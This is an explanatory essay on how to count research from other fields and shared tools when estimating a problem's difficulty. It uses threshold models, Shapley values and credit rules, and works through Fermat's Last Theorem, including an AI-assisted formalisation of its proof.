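# Counting research from other fields and shared tools when estimating how hard a problem is

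## Why the amount of past effort matters, and why its boundary is unclear

People who fund research or choose which problem to work on often need to estimate how hard an unsolved problem is. A common starting point is the amount of work that has already failed to solve it. That amount is difficult to measure because researchers often solve problems using results that other people produced for other reasons.

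Fermat's Last Theorem is a well-known case. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. The proof rests on the theory of elliptic curves and modular forms. Mathematicians had developed most of that theory without Fermat's claim in mind.

Protein structure prediction, the task of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has a similar history. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, predicted many structures almost as accurately as laboratory measurement. Its designers used neural networks, which computer scientists had developed mainly for other tasks, and trained them on a public archive of structures that biologists had measured over about fifty years for their own studies.

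The effort that went into proving Fermat's Last Theorem could mean only the work of the small number of mathematicians who set out to prove it, or it could also include the number theory that Wiles relied on, which would make the total far larger. The same ambiguity affects estimates for AI alignment, which is research meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, because alignment researchers draw on capabilities research, the much larger body of work meant to make AI systems able to do more.

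### The threshold model

In *How to Treat Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) sets out a simple model in which a problem's difficulty is a threshold, D. Researchers solve the problem completely once they have spent D resources on it, and not at all before then. Nobody knows D in advance, often not even to within an order of magnitude. His examples include an economical fusion reactor and the Goldbach conjecture, an old open question about prime numbers. He contrasts these with giving every child a laptop, which is also hard, but a planner could estimate its cost fairly well.

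The model suits one-off problems, especially research questions. Answering a question a second time is trivial, so there is no record of repeated attempts from which to estimate the resources needed. Splitting the question into parts is of limited help, since nearly all of the difficulty may lie in one part. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a fixed threshold is a simplification, because resources vary and researchers can be lucky or unlucky.

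Someone with so little idea of D can spread their belief evenly over doublings. On this view D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 person-years as between 100,000 and 200,000. Statisticians call such a starting belief a log-uniform prior. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that researchers succeed before their total spending reaches z is

P(D < z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

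where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of z inside the range adds the same chance of success.

In practice the question usually comes up after some failure. Suppose researchers have spent z₁ without success and expect to reach z₂. Before any work began, the chance that D lay between z₁ and z₂ was ln(z₂/z₁) / ln(y/x). The failure so far rules out every difficulty below z₁, and what remains had a starting probability of ln(y/z₁) / ln(y/x). Dividing one by the other gives

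P(success between z₁ and z₂, given failure up to z₁) = ln(z₂/z₁) / ln(y/z₁)

The lower bound x has dropped out, so the forecaster no longer needs to guess it.

Suppose researchers have spent 5,000 person-years on a problem and expect to spend 5,000 more in the next five years, and the highest plausible difficulty is 1,000,000 person-years. The chance that they solve it in those five years is ln(2) / ln(200), or 0.693 / 5.298, which is about 13%.

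The upper bound in that example is little more than a guess, but the answer does not depend on it very strongly. The chance is 23% with a bound of 100,000 and 9% with a bound of 10,000,000. In a follow-up essay on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt similarly points out that the guess about how much more work a problem needs enters through a logarithm, so even a poor guess will rarely change the result by more than a factor of about ten.

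The estimate is more sensitive to errors in past effort. After z units of failed effort, the chance that one further unit solves the problem is 1 / (z × ln(y/z)), where z appears outside the logarithm as well as inside it. In the invented example, that chance is about 1 in 26,000 per person-year, but if past effort were really 50,000 person-years, it would be about 1 in 150,000. Cotton-Barratt also takes an alternative from Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, a Pareto distribution with no upper limit. It puts the chance per extra unit at α/z, where α sets how much weight very hard cases receive, so past effort is again in the denominator.

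Some evidence suggests that doublings are the right unit. In *The Law of Logarithmic Returns*, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady pace while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though other causes may contribute. This evidence concerns whole fields, so it only indirectly supports the model for a single problem.

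The model also stops being useful once people know more about a problem. A commenter on the 2022 post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and gives the COVID-19 vaccine as an exception. Doubling spending from $100 billion to $200 billion could plausibly have brought a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $1 million to $2 million could not. A problem may also be impossible, in which case no amount of effort reaches D.

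### Whose resources?

Cotton-Barratt's definition refers to the point at which "D resources are expended", but he doesn't specify who spends them or for what purpose. The follow-up essay defines z as "the total resources invested so far", again without specifying either. A third essay, on the theory behind logarithmic returns, extends the model to a field with many problems. Cotton-Barratt gives each problem its own difficulty and adds up the difficulties as researchers work through the problems, so solving one never makes another easier.

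The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses narrower wording, defining a problem's solvability as the percentage of it that people could expect to solve by doubling the "resources dedicated to solving the problem". Read literally, that phrase excludes most of the mathematics in Wiles's proof.

What counts as past effort affects the estimate even in simple applications. In his own example, Cotton-Barratt assumes that annual spending on fusion research is $5 billion, that fusion would bring annual benefits of $1,000 billion, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. These inputs give a benefit of about $22 per extra dollar. He describes them as rough, and does not discuss whether the $5 billion should include work on superconducting magnets or heat-resistant materials that engineers do for other industries. If including that work raised the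 figure to $10 billion, the benefit would fall to about $11.

The *target problem* is the problem whose difficulty someone wants to estimate. The *effort tally* is the cumulative research effort they count against it, in person-years unless stated otherwise. *Directed effort* is research done to solve the target problem, such as Wiles's years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem. *Adjacent effort* is research done for other purposes whose results help or could help solve the target problem, such as the earlier study of elliptic curves. A *general-purpose tool* is a method, instrument, dataset or machine that serves many problems. Computers and neural networks are examples, and most of the work behind them is adjacent effort for any one target problem. *Spillover* is the benefit that research in one field brings to another. A *counting rule* determines which adjacent effort to include in the tally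 and what share of it to count.

Some existing tallies already depend on a rule about which work to count, though their makers may not call it that. The 2026 post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares several problems by person-years. It estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 person-years have gone into P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The range comes mostly from how much neighbouring work in complexity theory is included, since that work may or may not contribute to an eventual proof. The figures are a chatbot's rough estimates and aren't reliable as totals, but anyone making a more careful count would still have to decide how much of complexity theory to include.

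What counts as directed effort is also unclear. The same post estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of those. Their work was aimed at safety, but much of it was routine application of known standards. Without the inspectors, the estimate drops to roughly 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, and that still includes 500 to 1,200 for thermodynamics, whose founders were not working only on boilers.

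The starting date raises a similar difficulty, and so does the unit used to measure effort. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson estimated the chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. His model differs from Cotton-Barratt's but also updates on failure so far. His central estimate was 4% when he measured past effort in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computing power. The second and third estimates are higher mainly because the number of researchers and the computing power in use were both growing quickly. These 2021 estimates are included here to show how much the result depends on the unit.

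Davidson normally starts counting in 1956, when AI research began as a field. He also considers the objection that people have tried to automate their work since the beginning of society, so the count should start in 5000 BC. With one of his middle settings, counting every year since then equally cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. He rejects that result because a year in the ancient world brought far less technical progress than a modern one. He therefore still counts the early years, but weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance rises to about 3%.

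### Credit and prediction

Arguments about outside work often confuse the question of who deserves credit for a solution with that of which count of past effort best predicts when researchers will solve the problem.

Assigning credit means dividing up a success that has already happened. One approach is to calculate each input's but-for contribution, which is what would be lost if that input were removed and everything else kept. Another is to calculate its Shapley value, which is the average value it adds across every order in which the inputs could have arrived. Under either approach, the biologists who measured protein structures would probably get a large share of the credit for AlphaFold 2, because its designers had no comparable source of training data.

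A forecaster uses the tally of past effort to judge how hard a problem is, not to assign credit for solving it. The difference is clearest with failed attempts. Three centuries of unsuccessful proofs of Fermat's claim may deserve little credit for Wiles's success, but for someone judging the theorem's difficulty in 1950, they were the main evidence. The threshold model also treats failed attempts as evidence, raising its estimate of D with each person-year of failed work.

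Adjacent effort, by contrast, can earn a lot of credit for a solution while providing little evidence of how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt argues that past failure suggests greater difficulty only if the researchers could have recognised success. People working directly on a problem usually meet this condition. But a number theorist studying modular forms in 1960 might have held part of a proof of Fermat's claim without anyone noticing, so the lack of a proof from that work is weaker evidence that the theorem was hard. Forecasters therefore have a reason to count past adjacent effort at less than its full size.

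General-purpose tools also complicate forecasts. Thousands of research problems depend on computers. If each problem's tally of past effort included all the work that went into computing, that work would dominate most of the tallies, and they would no longer distinguish neglected problems from crowded ones. Computing may still deserve real credit in every case.

A forecaster also has to count the same kinds of work in past effort, expected effort and the upper bound, because the formula compares the three. If the upper bound is based on the largest directed efforts that ever solved a problem, but the tally for the target problem includes adjacent effort, the tally will appear closer to the bound than it is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* includes thermodynamics in its steam-engine total, so its alignment total also includes an estimated 100 to 1,200 person-years of research on how neural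 networks learn.

Leaving out adjacent effort is consistent, but it can miss the most important event. In the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, two readers discuss a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. One thinks the chance of success in the next 100 hours is probably above 1%, even if the problem looks very hard, because the student might find a trick. The other replies that a figure below 1% is reasonable if the student has tried every method they know and cannot learn new ones. A later comment leaves the disagreement open, but suggests that the answer depends partly on whether the student can learn new material. Research fields do get new material, much of it from people working on something else. A forecaster in 1980 could not have predicted from hours of directed effort alone that a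 link between elliptic curves and Fermat's claim was about to appear.

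## Rules for dividing shared effort, and what each does to a forecast

In a hypothetical case, a team spends 100 person-years on a problem in cell biology and solves it with a new kind of microscope. Engineers spent 10,000 person-years developing the microscope, and researchers on 500 different problems now use it. The effort behind the solution could be 100 person-years, 10,100 or something in between, depending on the counting rule.

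### Five counting rules

The simplest rule, and the easiest to apply, is to count only directed effort, which gives 100 person-years. People who work on a problem deliberately tend to leave a record in grants, job titles and papers. The rule works best for comparing problems that borrow from other fields to about the same extent. Its main fault is missing progress from elsewhere. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, gives research on ageing as an example. Few institutes study how to prevent the causes of ageing, while biomedical research as a whole receives far more money and probably accounts for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours still usually scores only direct effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to weight by usefulness.

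Counting everything the solution used, in full, gives 10,100 person-years. That is the right figure for estimating how much work the solution would take in a society that had to start without the microscope. But adding such figures across problems double-counts shared work. If all 500 problems include the microscope in full, their tallies together include 5 million person-years of microscope development, although the engineers did only 10,000. There is also no obvious place to stop counting, since the engineers relied on earlier work in optics, which relied on earlier work in glassmaking.

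The but-for rule counts an input according to what would be lost without it. All 10,000 person-years spent on the new microscope count if the team could not have solved the problem without it, and none count if an older model would have done just as well. This rule suits a funder who is deciding whether to pay for one input while everyone else's plans stay the same. But the shares need not add up to 100%. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case, in which every member of a group is essential. Each member's contribution is then the entire value, so the group cannot pay everyone what they contributed.

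The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this in 1953. He gave each input the average value it adds over all possible orders of arrival:

φᵢ = E[v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the set of inputs that arrived before input i, v is the value that a set of inputs can produce, and E is the average over orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, notes that no other division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable inputs must receive equal shares, and an input's shares in two separate projects must add up to its share in the two combined. The Shapley value is most useful for dividing credit for a finished result among people who all helped. Its main fault is that calculating it requires an estimate of what every combination of inputs would have achieved, and the number of combinations grows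 from 8 for three inputs to more than a million for 20.

The last rule divides the effort of developing a tool among the problems it serves, either equally or according to use. An equal split gives each of the 500 problems 20 person-years of microscope development, which brings the tally to 120. This rule counts no work twice. It works best for tools whose use somebody already measures, such as a telescope with bookable nights. For a theorem or a statistical method, citations are one rough substitute for measured use.

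This rule wrongly makes a problem's tally depend on how popular its tools are. If another 500 problems adopt the microscope, the original problem's tally falls from 120 to 110, even though nothing about that problem has changed. Sharing also often takes nothing away from each user. Five hundred groups can use the same theorem and each get the full benefit, although two groups cannot use the same telescope on the same night.

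### Credit in two small cases

The but-for rule and the Shapley value disagree even with only two inputs. Suppose the team and the microscope are both necessary. Removing either one loses the whole solution, so the but-for rule gives each 100% of the credit, for a total of 200%. The Shapley value averages what each input adds over the two orders in which they could arrive. The first to arrive achieves nothing alone and the second adds everything, so each gets half the credit.

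Suppose a rival company had spent another 10,000 person-years on a different microscope that would have worked equally well. The team's but-for share would still be 100%, because the problem would not have been solved without the team. Each microscope's share would be 0%, because the team could have used the other one, even though the team could not have solved the problem without a microscope.

The three inputs can arrive in six orders. In four of them, at least one microscope arrives before the team, so the team completes the solution. In the other two, the team arrives first and the next microscope completes the solution. The Shapley value is therefore 2/3 for the team and 1/6 for each microscope.

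Shapley works through the same structure with gloves. Each trader owns a left glove or a right glove, and only a pair has value, at one dollar. With one trader of each kind, each gets 50 cents. With one left glove and two right gloves, the left glove's owner gets 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. With eight right gloves, the left glove's owner gets 89 cents and the others get just over a cent each. A tool with many substitutes therefore gets very little credit, but always more than zero.

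The same difference appears when people estimate contributions in advance. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of building a suitable microscope. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Each company has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so the three but-for contributions add up to only 37.5%. The Shapley value gives each company about 29%, and these shares add up to the full 87.5%.

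Credit is a fraction of the solution. One way to convert it into a tally, which is an amount of work, is to multiply each input's effort by its share of the credit. The table does this for the but-for rule and the Shapley value, and gives the totals under the other three rules for comparison. It assumes that the team used only one of the two microscopes and that each microscope serves 500 problems.

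| Counting rule | One necessary microscope | Either of two microscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Directed effort only | 100 | 100 |
| Everything used, in full | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| But-for contribution | 10,100 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 5,050 | 3,400 |
| Equal split among problems | 120 | 120 |

Adding a rival microscope that the team never used cuts the but-for tally from 10,100 person-years to 100. The Shapley tally changes less, but it is odd in other ways. It includes only half of the team's own work when there is one microscope, and part of the work on the unused microscope when there are two.

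The Shapley tally also depends on how finely someone divides the inputs. If nine companies each made an essential part of the microscope, counting the parts separately gives ten essential inputs, each with a tenth of the credit. The tally then falls from 5,050 person-years to 1,010, although the amount of work is the same.

Shapley's paper also divides a harvest between a landlord and the peasants who work the land. The landlord's share depends on how the harvest grows as more peasants work. The same calculation applies to one microscope and ten researchers. The microscope gets half the credit if each extra researcher adds the same amount of progress, 1/11 if the problem needs all ten, and 10/11 if any one of them could have solved it with the microscope. A historian would often struggle to tell which case is closest to what happened.

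People also disagree about which kind of credit should guide decisions. Suppose two laboratories can spend a year either building an instrument together, which would yield 12 useful results in total, or working separately, which would yield 8 each. Working separately is better because it yields 16 results. But suppose one laboratory expects the other to join and claims every result that would be lost without its help. It would then credit itself with all 12 joint results and choose the instrument. Under the Shapley value, it would get credit for only 6, so it would work alone. Supporters of the Shapley value see this as a reason to prefer it wherever people can coordinate.

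Critics point out that the advice changes once somebody has committed. If one laboratory has already finished its half of the instrument, the other can choose between producing 12 results with the joint project and 8 without it. If it still credits itself with only 6 for the joint project, it will choose the 8. A reasonable compromise is to treat past decisions as fixed and divide credit only among people who still have a choice. When only one person does, the Shapley value and the but-for contribution are the same.

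For a forecaster, past adjacent work is already part of the background, whatever credit it deserves. The but-for rule, the Shapley value and the full count also require knowing which inputs the solution used, so a forecaster can apply them to an unsolved problem only by guessing what the solution will look like. Directed effort and present use of a tool can at least be observed today.

### Adding adjacent effort or multiplying directed effort

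A forecaster who does want to include adjacent work needs some idea of how it helps. In an additive model, it does the same kind of work as directed effort, only less efficiently:

effective effort = directed effort + s × adjacent effort

Here s is the fraction of adjacent research that counts toward the target problem. If s is 2%, fifty person-years of adjacent research contribute as much as one person-year of directed research.

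In a multiplicative model, adjacent research makes directed research more productive:

effective effort in a year = directed effort in that year × productivity

Productivity rises as adjacent research accumulates. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors treat spillovers in this way.

The two models differ most in what they predict when nobody works on the target problem. The additive model predicts continued progress, because adjacent research keeps adding to the total, while the multiplicative model predicts none. Ageing seems to fit the additive model fairly well, since a researcher who studies diabetes could find a way to slow ageing without setting out to do so. An old conjecture in mathematics is closer to the multiplicative model, because new theory makes a proof easier to find but somebody usually still has to look for one. Many problems probably combine the two models.

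The invented example from the previous section shows how large the difference can be. With 5,000 directed person-years so far, 5,000 more in the next five years and an upper bound of 1,000,000, the chance of success was 13%. Suppose there have also been 500,000 person-years of adjacent research, with 250,000 more to come over the same five years.

If all directed research stopped today, the tally would still rise from 15,000 effective person-years to 20,000 over five years under the additive model with a 2% share. With an upper bound of 200 times the tally, this gives a 5% chance of a solution in that time, compared with zero under the multiplicative model.

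A funder considering doubling the planned directed effort, from 5,000 person-years to 10,000, would also expect a different benefit under each model. In the additive model, doubling the effort raises the chance of success from 10% to 13%. In the multiplicative model, it raises the chance from 17% to 26%, assuming that productivity over the next five years is 50% above its past average, in line with the growth of adjacent research.

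80,000 Hours expects extra direct work to achieve less on problems where most of the work happens indirectly, because other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches. This is reasonable if indirect work substitutes for direct work. But if indirect work provides better tools, having a lot of it is a reason to expect each additional person to achieve more.

Past failures are also weaker evidence of difficulty in the multiplicative model. People who tried to prove Fermat's claim in 1800 had no theory of modular forms, so their failure is weak evidence of how hard the theorem was for someone who had that theory. A forecast should weight their years by the low productivity of the time, much as Davidson gives less weight to ancient years when he counts failed attempts to automate work.

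### What happens to the example forecast

The table below applies the additive model to the same example at three shares. The last two columns give the chance of success within five years, first with the upper bound left at 1,000,000 person-years and then with it kept at 200 times the current tally.

| Share of adjacent work counted | Tally now | Tally in five years | Chance with bound at 1,000,000 | Chance with bound at 200 times the tally |
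|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 10,000 | 13% | 13% |
| 2% | 15,000 | 25,000 | 12% | 10% |
| All | 505,000 | 760,000 | 60% | 8% |

The 60% is an error because the tally now includes adjacent work and the bound does not. The bound of 1,000,000 person-years was 200 times the original tally but is only about twice the new one, and the forecaster has learned nothing that would justify such optimism.

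The 12% figure contains the same mistake. It is still close to the original 13% because leaving the bound unchanged raises the chance by about as much as the slower growth of the new tally lowers it.

Once the upper bound is adjusted along with the tally, the remaining differences between forecasts come entirely from growth rates. The formula uses only the ratios of future effort to past effort and of the upper bound to past effort, so multiplying all three quantities by the same constant doesn't change the result. If every directed person-year, past and future, came with 100 person-years of adjacent research, and the same were true of the effort in the upper bound, a full count would make all three quantities 101 times larger and the chance would still be 13%.

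In the example, directed effort doubles over the five years, while adjacent effort grows by half. Counting adjacent work more heavily therefore makes the tally grow more slowly and lowers the chance from 13% to 8%. If adjacent research instead grew fourfold, from 500,000 to 2,000,000 person-years, a full count would raise the chance to 26%.

Cotton-Barratt expresses the same dependence in terms of time. If total effort z grows at a constant yearly rate f, it reaches the upper bound y after

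N = ln(y/z) / ln(1 + f)

years, and each of those years has the same chance of bringing the solution, as judged from today. With the bound at 200 times the effort so far, N is about 38 years if effort doubles every five years. It is about 65 years if effort grows by half every five years. The unit of effort makes no difference.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that one version of Davidson's forecast of artificial general intelligence treats each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one attempt at the problem. Here too, counting every researcher at half weight would not change the forecast, because the number of 1% increases would stay the same. Another version counts 1% increases in the largest amount of computing power that developers have used for a single AI system. Switching between the two versions does change the forecast, because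 researcher numbers and computing power grow at different rates.

### Using the same rule for solved problems

Keeping the bound at 200 times the tally is also an assumption. A forecaster would naturally base the bound on the effort that solved problems required. For his Pareto model, Cotton-Barratt likewise suggests using a broad class of solved problems to estimate how much weight to give very hard cases. Changing the counting rule leaves the factor of 200 unchanged only if the solved problems behind the bound borrowed from other fields in the same proportion as the target problem has.

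Suppose the hardest comparable problem took 1,000,000 directed person-years and 20,000,000 person-years of adjacent research. Under a full count, the upper bound is 21,000,000 person-years, about 42 times the target problem's tally of 505,000. The chance of success within five years is then 11%. This is higher than the 8% in the table because the target problem has already used more adjacent research, relative to its directed effort, than the solved problem did.

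Calendar time avoids some of this difficulty. Davidson considers a base rate from the research group AI Impacts, which looked at how long notable mathematical conjectures stayed open. It found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson thinks this is his least informative comparison for artificial general intelligence, because proving a conjecture is so unlike building a technology, but that the data behind it are the best he has. A year is a crude measure of effort, but it is the same for open and solved conjectures, and nobody has to decide how much neighbouring mathematics to include.

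80,000 Hours makes a similar point about its own framework, which scores a problem partly on how many resources it already receives and partly on how much of the problem doubling those resources would solve. Scorers normally count only direct effort, then lower the solvability score if much of the work happens indirectly. They could instead use a weighted measure of effort, and 80,000 Hours expects roughly the same answer as long as they use that measure for both scores.

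In the invented example, one extra person-year is 0.02% of the 5,000 directed person-years but only 0.0067% of the weighted tally of 15,000. Someone who counts only directed effort therefore sees a proportional increase three times as large. But a 1% increase in directed effort raises the weighted tally by only a third of 1%, so it should solve a third as much of the problem as a 1% increase in the tally would, which cancels the difference.

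The effects on neglectedness and solvability don't cancel if a scorer changes only one of the scores. The framework uses a logarithmic scale on which two points stand for a factor of ten. Counting a hundred times as many people lowers a problem's neglectedness score by four points, which makes the problem look a hundred times less promising unless its solvability score rises to match.

A forecaster can choose a counting rule partly for convenience, if they apply the same rule to the solved problems and the target. Counting only effort directed at the problem itself is a sensible default, because the record of solved problems already reflects the usual amount of borrowing from outside work. This default becomes misleading when the target relies on outside work much more or much less than the solved problems did, or when the outside work is growing at an unusual rate.

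## Three solved problems and the outside work behind them

Counting only directed effort is a fair default if the ratio of outside work to directed effort is roughly the same across solved problems. Fermat's Last Theorem, protein structure prediction and the Covid-19 vaccines have well-documented histories, so they give some idea of how much that ratio varies. The tallies below are rough because nobody recorded the hours worked. Where the records give only spending, each $200,000 counts as one person-year of research, including equipment.

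### Fermat's Last Theorem

Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem starts by assuming a counterexample, three positive whole numbers with aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. Considering only these primes is enough because earlier mathematicians had proved the theorem for exponents 3 and 4, and every larger exponent is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. The proof then shows that such a counterexample would produce an object that cannot exist.

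An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a cubic equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey took each supposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, and attached to it the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). The right-hand side is zero at three values of x, and the gaps between those values are aᵖ, bᵖ and cᵖ. A curve whose gaps are all perfect pth powers would be very strange, and Frey suspected that it could not be modular. An elliptic curve is modular, roughly speaking, if a highly symmetric function called a modular form encodes how many solutions its equation has when only remainders on division by a prime matter.

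Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what had to be proved to confirm Frey's suspicion, and Kenneth Ribet published the proof in 1990. Ribet showed that if Frey's curve came from a modular form, it would also come from simpler and simpler ones, down to a level where none exist.

The remaining step was to prove that curves of this kind are always modular. Yutaka Taniyama, Goro Shimura and André Weil had proposed that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular, but most experts in 1991 thought a proof was out of reach. Wiles needed to prove this only for "semistable" curves, a class that includes Frey's. He studied each curve through its Galois representations, which record how the symmetries of algebraic numbers rearrange certain points on the curve. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem gave him a starting point, a representation for the prime 3 that comes from a modular form. Where the prime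 3 did not work, he switched to 5. He then used deformation theory, which describes all the ways of extending such a representation, to show that the extensions he needed were modular too. He announced the proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a gap. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor closed it in a second paper, published with the first in 1995.

In *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2024), Colin McLarty traces the proof to two initially unconnected beginnings in the late 1960s. Yves Hellegouarch and Vadim Demyanenko independently noticed that elliptic curves with certain odd properties would make Fermat's claim false. Robert Langlands wrote to Weil in 1967 with a plan to unify large parts of number theory and analysis. The table gives the origin of each main ingredient.

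| Ingredient | Origin | Made with Fermat's claim in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Ancient and early modern work on cubic equations, then Poincaré, Mordell and Weil | No |
| Modular forms | Nineteenth-century complex analysis | No |
| Grothendieck's algebraic geometry | A project of the 1950s and 1960s to unify geometry and number theory | No |
| Langlands–Tunnell theorem | Langlands's programme, around 1980 | No |
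| Galois deformations | Barry Mazur's general theory, 1980s | No |
| Frey's curve, Serre's conjecture, Ribet's theorem | The 1980s link between Fermat and modularity | Mostly |
| Modularity of semistable curves | Wiles and Taylor, 1986 to 1994 | Yes |

Some of these answers are less clear than they look. Fermat studied equations that mathematicians now treat as elliptic curves, and his methods are still part of the theory. Wiles had wanted to prove the theorem since he was ten, so his work counts as directed effort. But number theorists had more use for the modularity result than for Fermat's claim, which has few consequences. A tally of the effort spent on the modularity conjecture would include the same years of Wiles's work.

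Mazur is a clearer case. The proof needed several results from his 1977 and 1978 papers on the points of elliptic curves, but McLarty notes that Mazur "was not aiming at FLT per se".

Much of the work on Fermat's Last Theorem did not contribute to its proof. Mathematicians spent more than a century extending an approach based on factorising aⁿ + bⁿ, which remained the main way of proving new cases until the 1980s. After a prize of 100,000 gold marks was announced in 1908, amateurs and others produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. If each took a month, together they took about 50 person-years.

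### What the proof of Fermat needs

Formalising Wiles's proof gives a better inventory of its prerequisites than a list of what he cited, which would leave out the work his sources rely on. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Everything the proof relies on must then be explicit.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. He explains in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that the papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles run to about 150 pages but have many references. He planned to formalise a more modern version of the argument, but not the older results it relies on. The project's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* therefore lets contributors assume theorems that were in print by the end of 1989. Its examples include Mazur's theorem on elliptic curves and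 one of Langlands's main results, both of which come from outside the effort to prove Fermat's claim.

In August 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude formalised the whole proof, including those older results, in 11 days. Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. The formal proof builds on Mathlib, Lean's existing library of mathematics, and adds 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Two independent checking programs accepted the result. Buzzard compiled the code himself and described it as a formalisation of thousands of pages of literature, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. His own project continues, with funding until September 2029, and he still plans to add foundational number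 theory to Mathlib and write a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

The formalisation gives only a partial count of the outside work. Claude proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs, so the count leaves out most of the fields they came from. For comparison, the Stacks Project, an open reference work that covers much of modern algebraic geometry, is about 7,654 pages long, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. The number of theorems is also a poor measure of labour. A lemma that took Claude a minute to write may have taken somebody years to discover, and a finished proof doesn't include the approaches that were abandoned along the way.

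Logicians have asked which axioms the proof needs. Alexander Grothendieck's school described some of its tools using "universes", sets so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. Wiles's paper never mentions universes but cites work that uses them. In *The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic*, McLarty (2011) rebuilt the tools in a much weaker system, which deals with numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on up to any fixed level. *Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics* (2016) describes Harvey Friedman's conjecture that a far weaker system still, elementary function arithmetic, is enough to prove the theorem.

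Even if Friedman is right that a proof exists that uses none of Grothendieck's machinery, the machinery's but-for contribution could still be greater than zero. McLarty points out that Ribet had to combine many earlier results, which was feasible only because they were stated concisely and in similar terms. A proof without those tools might be so long that nobody would have found it. An effort tally depends on how much harder the search would have been without them, which logic alone cannot determine.

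### Borrowing in both directions

Work on Fermat's Last Theorem also contributed to number theory. *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (Quanta Magazine, 2019) describes the failed attempts of earlier centuries as the source of entire branches of mathematics, including parts of the number theory that Wiles later used. Some of the outside work behind his proof therefore came from earlier attempts to prove the theorem. After 1995, other mathematicians extended Wiles's method and within about five years proved that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

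How much Fermat's Last Theorem contributed to number theory depends partly on a disputed point about Ernst Kummer. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of the whole theorem. It assumed that certain numbers built from complex roots of 1 can be factored into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers can. Kummer had already found that this fails, first at exponent 23, and he invented "ideal" factors to make up for it. His idea grew into the theory of ideals, which is now basic to algebra and is used throughout the proof of the theorem.

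In his 1977 book on Fermat's Last Theorem, the historian Harold Edwards disputed the traditional story that Kummer invented ideal factors to rescue his own failed proof of the theorem. Edwards argued that Kummer cared more about reciprocity laws, which describe when a prime and some square or higher power leave the same remainder on division by another prime. Kummer called Fermat's claim a curiosity rather than a central part of number theory. McLarty takes a middle position, that Fermat's claim was one reason mathematicians studied this kind of factorisation, but not the first.

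Kummer's years of work count as directed effort if the traditional story is right, but most of them count as adjacent effort if Edwards is right. The work and its use to Wiles are the same in either case, which is a weakness of any rule that depends on motives.

### A tally for Fermat

If the equivalent of two mathematicians worked full-time on Fermat's Last Theorem from 1637 to 1994, directed effort comes to about 700 person-years, nearly all of it unsuccessful.

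A second count adds the results the proof uses. Wiles and Taylor spent roughly nine person-years on their 150 pages, or one person-year for every 17 pages. If the older literature behind the proof comes to 3,000 pages and took the same effort per page, it adds about 180 person-years, for a total near 900.

This second count includes three centuries of failed attempts on Fermat's claim but only the successes of neighbouring fields, even though nobody in those fields knew in advance which results would matter. If an average of 300 people worked on elliptic curves, modular forms and algebraic geometry between 1900 and 1990, counting all their work adds 27,000 person-years and brings the total to about 28,000.

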